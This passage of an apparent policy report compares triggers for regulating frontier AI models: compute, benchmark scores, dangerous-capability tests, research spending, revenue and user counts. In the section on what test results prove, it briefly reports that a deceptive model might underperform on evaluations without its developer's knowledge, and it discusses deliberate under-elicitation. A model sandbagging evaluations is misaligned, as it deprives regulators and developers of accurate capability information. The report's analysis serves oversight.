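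The regulator would begin by choosing the benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests of general ability that anyone can download and that the field already accepts (more than 100 citations would be one sign of this). As a rough limit, a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. They propose six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions with ten options each, GPQA Diamond consists of the expert-level science questions on which o1 did well, MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a mathematics test, and HumanEval consists of programming problems. SWE-Bench Verified and MLE-Bench test the model as an agent on longer software and machine-learning tasks. These two are expensive, so providers would run only part of each.

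For a demonstration, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran four benchmarks on 33 models, leaving out the two agent tests. This gave them a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Within each column, they subtracted the average and divided by a measure of the spread, which puts easy and hard tests on the same scale. They then used principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so this weighted sum, called the first principal component, serves as a measure of general ability:

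Score = Σ cᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ and sᵢ are the average and the spread for that benchmark, and cᵢ is its weight in the first component. Once the table is fixed, everything except xᵢ is a constant. A provider can then put its results, written as fractions between 0 and 1, into a single equation:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

P is the result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA Diamond, M on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval. Each benchmark has between 23% and 26% of the weight in the first component. GPQA Diamond has the largest multiplier in the equation because the models' results on it were closer together, so each percentage point counts for more.

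Finally, the regulator picks a reference model on the border of the most advanced group and uses that model's score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an illustration. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, scored at least that high.

Suppose the developer of the example model has taught it to reason and runs the tests twice, once with short answers and once with long ones. All the test results in this table are invented:

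| Benchmark | Multiplier | Short answers | Points | Long answers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.43 | 1.41 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.85 | 1.68 | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Score | | | 0.81 | | 1.98 |

The model is below the GPT-4o threshold when it gives short answers and well above it when it gives long ones. Its training compute is the same in both runs, so both fall on the same side of any training-compute threshold.

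Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that weights the four results equally. GPT-4o averages 0.638, and the example model averages 0.62 with short answers and 0.735 with long ones, so the outcome doesn't change. They recommend this version if the regulator wants a rule that most people can follow, and they think it would lose very little accuracy.

### What the trial data can support

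The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the table, so a single score leaves out nearly a third of the differences between the models. Such a score could greatly understate a model's ability in an area where it is unusually good, such as programming. The second component accounts for 18% of the variation and the third for 6%. In the earlier research that inspired the method, the first three together accounted for 97%.

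The ranking also differs from a ranking by compute. Llama 3.1 405B, which Erben and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 0.52 and would fall below the GPT-4o threshold. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83 and would easily exceed it. DeepSeek-V3 shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1, whose training compute Caparelli Piochi puts at about a third of the European threshold. The compute threshold would therefore cover Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, while the benchmark threshold would do the reverse. If the law is meant to find the most capable models, the benchmark score identifies them better in this case.

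R1 itself came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that this run was broken and present the table only as a proof of concept. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, came 32nd, perhaps for the same reason. It scored less than 3% on three of the tests but 80% on HumanEval. A test that cuts reasoning short will rate reasoning models as weak, so a regulator designing a trigger to deal with inference has to decide how many tokens each model may use. The regulator could test each model at the largest reasoning budget that its provider offers, as Caparelli Piochi suggests for dangerous-capability evaluations.

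Other entries are also odd. For example, an old Llama model with 7 billion parameters is listed at 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above o1-preview. This is presumably either an error or one of the few missing results that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated.

They tested the method's robustness by adding random noise to the results, dropping benchmarks, or dropping models. They compared the new rankings with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.91, which means that 23 of the 528 pairs switched order. Dropping one benchmark gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and dropping two gave between 0.80 and 0.88. Even when they removed 30 of the 33 models at random, tau averaged 0.81.

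They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. The tests suggest that the exact weights hardly matter, as expected when results on different benchmarks rise and fall together. But the tests provide less assurance about models near the threshold. Mistral Large missed it by 0.05 and would have reached it with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. With the rounded multipliers in the published equation, GPT-4o scores 0.98 and misses its own threshold. Random noise also doesn't resemble the kind of fault that put R1 in 31st place.

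### Keeping the threshold at the frontier

To avoid wastefully running every benchmark on every model, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose ending tests early for weak models. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would be tested on GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with cutoffs of 40% and 45%, and only those that passed would go on to the remaining benchmarks. In the trial data, 19 of the 33 models drop out at the first step. If missing either of the next two cutoffs is enough to stop, another three drop out, while all nine models at or above GPT-4o's score get through. This is encouraging, but the cutoffs are only illustrative, and the models that drop out at the first step include R1.

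The regulator would update the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Their table includes neither model, but it lists o1-preview with a score of 2.79. If that were the threshold, only two of the 33 models would reach it, and the example model would score below it even with long answers.

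A moving threshold fits the Act's definition, since the most advanced models of one year are ordinary the next. But a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out. Erben and colleagues suggest setting the compute threshold to catch the top 10 to 20 models, which has the same weakness. Both methods keep the regulator's workload manageable, but they eventually stop covering models whose abilities haven't changed.

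Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated, and drop it, when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. They thought HumanEval might have stopped separating the leading models by May 2025. They called GPQA Diamond clearly unsaturated as of February 2025, and the highest result in their table was 71.7%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a GPQA Diamond score of 96% for GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model. The test would still qualify under the one-point rule, but only four points remain to separate better models from Astra. The real maximum may be below 100% because some questions may have wrong answer keys or no answer, and the proposal would let the regulator lower the maximum to account for this.

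To replace a benchmark, the regulator would have to run the new test on the reference model and a wide range of others, then calculate new weights and a new threshold. A score of 1.5 under the new set of benchmarks would not mean the same as 1.5 under the old one, so the regulator could not easily use the trigger to tell whether models in general were becoming more capable.

### From general ability to specific dangers

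*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well common benchmarks cover the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The researchers used language models to classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, after checking this method against a sample labelled by human experts. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own.

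The zeros are less surprising than they look, because Prandi and colleagues left out programming benchmarks such as HumanEval. The six benchmarks they used consist of questions and answers, a format that can hardly show whether a model would copy itself to another computer. Still, the study gives a good reason not to conclude that a model is dangerous because it scores high on general benchmarks, or safe because it scores low.

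Vanschoren, who wrote the benchmark proposal with two co-authors, suggests adding safety tests to it. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), he argues that a model can be below the frontier in general ability and still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. He would therefore classify models by both their general capabilities and the harmful behaviour they show in safety tests.

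Because thorough safety testing is expensive, he divides it into two tiers. In the first, every general-purpose model undergoes cheap capability benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, possibly in simulated conversations with users. A model that scores below a minimum and shows no warning signs would generally be exempt from further testing. The remaining models go on to the second tier, which tests for specific dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models intended for high-risk fields, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would go to the second tier regardless of their first-tier scores.

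The example model's results are invented. If GPT-4o's score is the minimum, the model would be exempt if it gave short answers on the first-tier tests, but would move to the second tier if it gave long ones. A generous inference budget is therefore at least as important for the first-tier tests as for the second-tier tests.

The scheme doesn't fully solve the problem that Vanschoren starts from. A model with modest general scores but unusual hacking skill could pass the first tier, because that tier's quick tests cover manipulation and loss of control, not hacking. It would be given the cyber tests only if its provider intended it for a high-risk field, and a provider may not know about the skill or mention it. Adding a short cyber and biology test to the first tier would help, at some extra cost to every provider.

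The available tests also vary a lot in quality. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing quite mature, with benchmarks for offensive skills, phishing and autonomous attacks. Tests for manipulation are at an early stage. One of his examples is OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI model tries to persuade another to hand over money. Success at this may not carry over to humans. For loss of control, he points to METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete half the time. This measure is relevant but doesn't test whether a model would resist its operators.

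Some safety benchmarks measure whether a model will help with dangerous requests, rather than whether it can. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, tests how well models resist prompts for dangerous or illegal material across 12 categories, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. A model that refuses every such prompt may still have the knowledge, and if its developer releases the weights, other people may be able to train the refusals away. A trigger based on refusals would therefore measure the developer's safeguards, and could exempt a capable model whose safeguards a regulator would want to check.

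### Capability thresholds in developers' policies

AI companies have used capability triggers in their own policies since 2023, but these triggers have a different consequence from the European threshold. Under these policies, a company whose model crosses a capability threshold may go ahead with training or release only if it has adequate safeguards.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose using compute as a first filter and test results to decide when more safeguards are necessary, as Heim and Koessler do. A direct estimate of risk would be the best basis for that decision, but such estimates are still unreliable for AI, which has little accident history and a very large number of possible uses. Other industries already use them; in American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than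 once in a billion flight-hours.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk estimates, for now, mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the steps by which a model's abilities might lead to a particular harm. They would then set the capability threshold at the point where the risk becomes unacceptable without further safeguards. This is more demanding than companies' practice in 2024, when, according to Koessler and colleagues, they mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely it was. Thresholds set that way can be too strict where other obstacles make harm unlikely, and they may allow more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, or the reverse, without anyone having chosen this.

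By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with capability thresholds for areas such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Koessler and colleagues knew of no regulator that had yet used capability thresholds.

Companies still need to decide when to run the tests, and compute can help. Heim and Koessler cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as one under which a company can use "effective compute" to decide when to test. Effective compute is the training compute that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms made the example model as good as an older design trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, its effective compute would be four times its actual 9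 × 10^24. A company that tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute would then run a new round of tests, even if it had used no more actual compute than for its previous model.

Heim and Koessler recommend against replacing the legal threshold with one based on effective compute. There is no agreement on which measure of performance to use or whether to apply it before or after post-training. If the measure is prediction error, effective compute is no better than training compute as a guide to risk, and it could miss much of what a model gains from reasoning at length. If the measure is a benchmark, effective compute has all the benchmark's weaknesses. An outsider would also need confidential information about a company's algorithms to check the figure. These problems are smaller inside the company, because staff can pick one measure and apply it consistently.

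On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its policy. The release began two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Crossing this threshold led OpenAI to restrict one dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model available, which a compute threshold alone could not do. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, made the classification and chose the safeguards. A law that used such a trigger would need someone independent to do at least part of this.

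### What a test result can prove

Heim and Koessler object to capability tests as a first filter mainly because the results come too late to decide how a model should be protected during training. Forecasters who have tried to predict the results have disagreed widely.

They also object to the cost, which is a stronger objection to dangerous-capability tests than to general benchmarks. Under the limits Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, running six benchmarks would take at most about $6,000 and 18 days of one person's work, while pre-training the example model would cost about $6.3 million. Tests in which biologists or security experts spend weeks probing a model are much more expensive, and few organisations can do them.

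Test results are also harder to verify than compute. To check a result, an official may have to repeat the test, which requires access to the model and staff who know how to run it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that regulators might lack this expertise and that no mature industry of outside testers existed. They added that published results could reveal a company's progress in algorithms to its competitors.

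Even an honest tester can get very different results from the same model. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the answers a lot, and the surrounding software can matter even more. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of interactive environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that presents the tasks to the model and passes back its actions). It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working context. A legal threshold of 80% would have covered Astra only if it was tested with the second harness.

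Which result should count depends on the purpose of the trigger. A regulator trying to identify the most advanced models needs a fair comparison, and the foundation treats the standard-harness result as the like-for-like figure. A regulator trying to find out whether a model is dangerous should look at the best result a determined user could get, which may require the developer's own tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose the first purpose. They argue that the agent tests need only a command line, a Python tool and a code editor, because the method relies on relative differences between models rather than each model's maximum score. That reasoning doesn't apply to the dangerous-capability tests in Vanschoren's second tier.

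Developers may also lower their scores on purpose. They could train a model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, or "under-elicit" it by running the tests in a way that doesn't show its full ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator got a much better result using the provider's stated methods, the regulator's result would prevail. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers look at the same benchmarks. Reputation would probably be a weaker deterrent than they hope, since a company could advertise results from its best harness and submit lower ones from the official procedure, with a plausible explanation for the gap. Heim and Koessler add that a deceptive model might underperform without its developer's knowledge.

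A high score on a capability test is better evidence than a low one. If a model completes a difficult cyberattack in a realistic test, it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, the wrong tools or too few tokens. However, Prandi and colleagues note that test questions often leak into training data, so a model may have memorised the answers to a public benchmark. Private questions would reduce this problem. With that precaution, a capability test is a good basis for applying the law to a model below the compute threshold, but a poor basis for exempting one above it.

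Heim and Koessler give different reasons for a similar division between compute thresholds and capability tests. They judge that capability evaluations correlate better with risk than training compute does, but that compute is easier to measure, harder to circumvent and easier for outsiders to verify. Using compute as the first filter keeps the number of tests low, but nobody would then test the example model, or any other model below the threshold, unless another rule required it.

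### A biological model that both measures miss

ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, is a test of how much that gap matters. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reports in *ESM3* that it used the model to design a new fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% similar to the nearest known one. To find it, the company made and tested two rounds of 96 candidates each in the laboratory.

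Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 should fall under the Act's heaviest duties. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to attack to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing an agent and turning it into a weapon. This help would matter even if no single step became easy, because an attacker has to complete all seven.

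The evidence for the danger is thin. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments, and they acknowledge that the chain simplifies practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale removed virus-related data from the open version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on an official US list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The two larger versions are available only through the company's own service, which has safety filters.

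The gap in the law is much easier to establish. EvolutionaryScale gives the largest version's training compute as just over 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the European threshold. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, but this seems to be a mistake. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens of training data, so one pass through the data would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the formula 6ND. This version, which anyone can download and which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, would then fall at less than a thousandth of the threshold.

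General benchmarks would miss ESM3 as well. It doesn't process or produce human language, so it can't be tested on MMLU-Pro and would have no score under Hobbhahn and colleagues' method. They warn that tests have to match the abilities being assessed, and that coding benchmarks, for example, would not help to assess biological abilities. A test of protein design could rank ESM3 against similar tools, and a test focused on dangerous proteins could show whether EvolutionaryScale's precautions work. But only a regulator already interested in biological models would think of requiring such specialist tests.

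A separate compute threshold for biology would cover some of these models. The US executive order's 10^23 threshold for biological models covered the largest ESM3, but probably not the open version. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* lists another protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, at six times the threshold. EvolutionaryScale reports that larger versions of ESM3 solve harder design problems. This is some evidence against Heim and Koessler's doubts about compute thresholds in biology, though it comes from the developer and covers only one family of models.

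In Europe, a test result alone would not bring ESM3 under the heaviest duties. The Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk only if it is general-purpose, and its guidelines normally reserve that term for models that generate language, or images or video from text. Annex XIII, however, mentions biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission count a model that does many different tasks within biology as general-purpose, designate ESM3 on that basis, and revise the guidelines to match. Parliament and the member states could instead amend the Act so that systemic risk no longer depends on generality, which would be more secure but much slower. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest adding such models to the EU's export controls, though these would not stop misuse by someone already in the Union.

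## Company size, spending and number of users as triggers

Some proposals base their triggers on the company that builds a model, or on how many people use the model, rather than on its compute, benchmark scores or dangerous-capability test results. These triggers don't depend on where a model's abilities come from, so a developer would not escape the law by shifting compute from training to inference. But they are less direct evidence of what a particular model can do.

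### A trigger based on research spending

Dean Ball predicted soon after o1's release that compute thresholds would fail, and he later helped propose a replacement. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers, whatever the properties of their models. Developers' legal duties would then extend to their risky activities in general.

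Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on general models counts, meaning models intended to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person or better. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $1 billion would pay for pre-training the example model about 159 times. The wording is only an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

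Their main evidence that compute thresholds become outdated is o1-mini. They cite a Microsoft paper that put it at about 100 billion parameters, the same size as the example model, though they warn that the figure could be wrong. If it is right, pre-training o1-mini with 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 167 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as the example model's 15 trillion, so California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Under a spending trigger, coverage would have depended only on OpenAI's budget.

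A spending trigger also avoids many of the arguments about what counts as training. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier copy, a regulator counting FLOP has to decide whether to count the repeated work, but the money is research spending either way. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder cases. A future model might keep learning from its users, so that all its inference would arguably be training. Or a model above the threshold might design a more efficient successor that falls below it. American states could answer such questions differently, so the same model could be covered by the law in one state but not another.

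Spending can also be hard to measure. A company may use one data centre for both research and customers, and the sample wording doesn't specify how to divide the cost, or whether to count the cost of chips in the year of purchase or spread it over their working life. But this matters only for companies whose spending is near $1 billion, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies are at the frontier. They expect these companies and their budgets to change much more slowly than their models, and think legislators without technical training could follow such changes more easily.

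This argument is convincing when developers change how they spend their money, as OpenAI did with o1, but much less so if building a leading model becomes cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated research might discover designs that need less training compute, which would make a compute threshold a worse guide. The same discovery could let more companies reach the frontier, as in Caputo's scenario, and a spending trigger would miss those with small budgets.

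### Risks that don't belong to one model

Some risks come from how a company operates. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Several models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Rules that apply to each model separately could fail to cover the risk of combining them.

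Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose safe products can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. American law regulates many financial companies by size but regulates medicines one product at a time. A company-based law could require regular reports on new capabilities across everything the developer is training, storing or running. Regulators would then not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

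A good argument against using dangerous capabilities as the trigger is that if a company comes under the law only when it finds one, it has a reason not to look. A company already covered because of its spending doesn't have that reason, although it might still avoid tests that could lead to extra duties.

Lawmakers could also keep a compute trigger but apply the duties to the whole company. Any developer that had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP would then have duties covering its smaller models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, though it would bring back the problems of counting compute.

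### Evasion and small companies

A developer might try to stay under a spending trigger by splitting its research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other fields of law already deal with this; banking regulation, for instance, treats companies under common control as one. Such a split would also be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier.

They have more trouble with small companies that have dangerous models. They accept that regulating the largest developers may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else. They suggest investing heavily in more resilient critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight. That argument supports regulating large companies, but not regulating only them. Their sample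 wording would probably also leave out the protein-design model ESM3, at any level of spending, because it isn't intended for a wide range of intellectual tasks.

Some of the best objections to company-based triggers came in April 2025, when Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, commented on a draft by experts advising California's governor. They argued that the special risks of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) come from the models themselves, not from their creators, who vary considerably. They preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures, especially capability tests. Inference had not changed their view, because a model with more training compute still tends to do better at any given level of inference. Ruiloba Portilla's test data later supported this.

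Arnold and Bernardo would protect small businesses through exemptions or lighter duties, without making size the main trigger. A regulator could also release a model from some duties if the model had been in use for months without adding to a particular risk. They discussed developer-level thresholds in general and did not consider one based on AI research spending.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups and would benefit from exemptions for them, prefers revenue as a trigger. Its *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* points out that several companies increasingly train the same model in turn, which makes it hard to decide whose training cost should count. Revenue is easier to attribute and roughly indicates which companies can afford to comply. But a revenue threshold could miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a very large model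 before it has any customers. California's SB 53 uses revenue only as a second test, reserving its strictest rules for frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

### California's four kinds of threshold

The final version of the California draft, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June and later influenced SB 53. The working group that wrote it considered four kinds of threshold:

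| What the threshold measures | Example | The working group's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Generally undesirable if it uses ordinary business measures |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Should not stand alone, but may work as a first filter |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Promising, but it is unclear which evaluations to trust |
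| The impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

The working group objected to ordinary measures of company size because small organisations can build influential models, as DeepSeek did. Even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by head count, while a huge company in another industry could qualify after a few experiments with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids much of this problem because it counts only spending on general AI. It would still miss a company that builds a leading model on less than $1 billion a year.

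The group's criticisms of training-compute thresholds included the shift to inference, the difficulty of accounting for distillation and synthetic data, and that compute does not measure how widely people use a model. It still thought compute might be the best of the cost measures, because training costs and dataset sizes are hard to compare between developers. Some commenters on the draft called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more strongly, but all accepted that the thresholds had significant flaws. In the final version, the group strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone.

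The group's general advice was to choose a threshold that matches the law's purpose. A law meant to spare startups could use head count or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse could use capability tests. But timing can rule out an otherwise suitable measure. For example, a developer can count a model's users only after release, so a threshold based on users takes effect too late to make the developer protect the training run.

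Outsiders should also be able to check the measurement. The group warned that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. Research spending is fairly easy to predict and check, because a company plans its budget in advance and auditors can inspect its accounts.

The group concluded that no single measure would be enough, and pointed to the EU AI Act's list of additional criteria in Annex XIII. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace a measure, not just adjust its threshold. It did not say whether a developer should have to meet one of the combined tests or all of them.

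### Counting users

Reach already has some legal standing in Europe, where the European Commission's *Recital 111* treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, explains how a regulator could measure reach.

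They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model, including chatbot users and developers whose software sends requests to the model. Reading an AI-written article doesn't count, because otherwise nearly every internet user would be included in the reach of every major model.

The basic measure is the number of registered users who send more than N requests to a model in a given period, such as a month. Röttger and colleagues leave N open but would set it above one, to exclude people who try a model once. For services without registration, they would count IP addresses, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

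Users who reach a model through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to the model, are harder to count because one API customer may run an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require the app's operator to report how many users it has. Some people would be counted twice, but the researchers expect the effect on the totals to be negligible. They reject public figures such as downloads because these don't show how many people use a model, and they reject surveys because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

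Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering a model to enough users, including those that host another company's model, send the regulator monthly figures for each model, which the regulator would add up. They expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and suggest that reach might become relevant to a model's classification at millions of users. They would start the reporting several months before setting these numbers, because little public data exists. They don't address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

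Their user count doesn't convert directly into Annex XIII's figure of 10,000 registered business users. Those businesses could represent 10,000 people if all were self-employed, or 5 million if each had 500 employees using the model. The Annex also counts businesses to which the provider has made the model available, whether or not they use it much. It lists registered end-users as a separate criterion but gives no number for them.

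The study mainly concerns bias and misinformation. A slight political slant in a chatbot's answers may have little effect on one user but could affect public opinion if millions use the chatbot, even if its model is far from the frontier. Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". The heaviest duties only partly address these harms, since protecting a model's weights from theft does not reduce bias. The provider of a popular but ordinary model could also challenge its classification, because Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

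The number of users is a poor substitute for measuring inference. If a million people each ask the example model 30 questions a month and get 1,000-token answers, the model uses 6 × 10^21 FLOP a month. The total is the same if 10,000 people each ask 30 questions but get 100,000-token answers, because each answer takes 100 times as much compute. The number of users rises with total inference only when people use the model in similar ways.

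### Two companies compared

Suppose a large company spends $5 billion a year on general AI research, and its biggest model is a reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has 20 million users in the EU, including 30,000 registered businesses. A small company spends $300 million a year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That model has 40,000 EU users and 2,000 registered businesses. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the large company's training run costs $3.5 million and the small company's costs $140 million.

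| Test | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes |
| More than $1 billion in research spending | Yes | No |
| More than 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion | No | No |
| More than 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| At least 1 million EU users | Yes | No |
| At least 10,000 registered business users | Yes | No |

The two models could be about equally capable. By Ord's February rule of thumb, 100 times the usual inference would make the large company's model perform like one trained with about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the small company's model gives only short answers, it has little or no advantage. Either test alone would cover only one of the companies. Requiring both high compute and high spending would cover neither, which would keep the number of regulated companies low but is a serious flaw if the law is meant to catch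 dangerous models.

A rule that applies when either condition is met covers both companies, but it puts duties on a small one. Lighter duties of the kind Arnold and Bernardo suggest could reduce that burden. The small company's case may also become more common. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the same training run would cost about $35 million four years later. But if the small company had the 9 × 10^24 FLOP example model instead, it would meet neither condition, however long the model's answers were, and a regulator would need test results to know that the model deserved attention.

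## Why the European Union kept its threshold

The AI Act already allows for most of these triggers. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP because of its test results or its users, and it can change the figure itself by delegated act. By May 2026, twenty months after OpenAI released o1, it had not changed the figure, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review". The threshold seems to have survived because this review had not ended, rather than because anyone had decided in its favour. The reasons have to be inferred from expert advice, lobbying and press reports about internal documents.

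### The advice to raise it

Erben and colleagues gave the most detailed advice in their compute study, one of six studies that the Joint Research Centre published on 14 October 2025. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. The centre's pool of 15 experts had worked closely with the Commission's AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025, so the office probably knew the advice before the duties began to apply in August 2025.

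A tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only 17 to 20 months of growth in training compute for leading models, at the four- to fivefold annual rate of 2018 to 2024. A threshold that rose at that rate from December 2023, when the EU's legislators reached their final agreement on the Act, would have reached 10^26 between May and August 2025. By October 2026 it would have been between about 5 × 10^26 and 9.5 × 10^26. These figures assume that the earlier growth continued, which is uncertain because training compute probably dipped for GPT-5.

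Erben and colleagues describe reasons to lower the threshold and reasons to raise it. As algorithms improve, a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering the same abilities. But society may also adapt, for example by using other AI models to defend against attacks, so an ability that was once dangerous may need less oversight. That is a reason to raise the threshold, and another is that officials can assess only a limited number of models.

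These aims can require very different thresholds. As a rough calculation, suppose that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^25 and marked a fixed level of ability would fall to 1.1 × 10^24, well below the example model's 9 × 10^24. One that followed the largest training runs would rise to 1.6 × 10^26. The two would differ by a factor of 144, so no figure in between could serve both aims.

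Erben and colleagues choose a threshold that follows the largest training runs. When older abilities spread to smaller models, they would use other regulatory tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort. A lower threshold would cover many old models, so the regulator might have to add a condition based on when a model was developed.

Their target of 10 to 20 models is harder to justify, because they say they can't determine the authorities' capacity. If the AI Office could examine 50 models, the same reasoning would support a lower threshold.

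Raising the threshold would also widen the gap that o1 exposed. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much as the example model, is above the current threshold but would be below the new one. Ord's February rule of thumb implies that 100 times the usual inference would make it perform like a model trained with about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The provider would no longer have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model.

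### How many models the threshold covers

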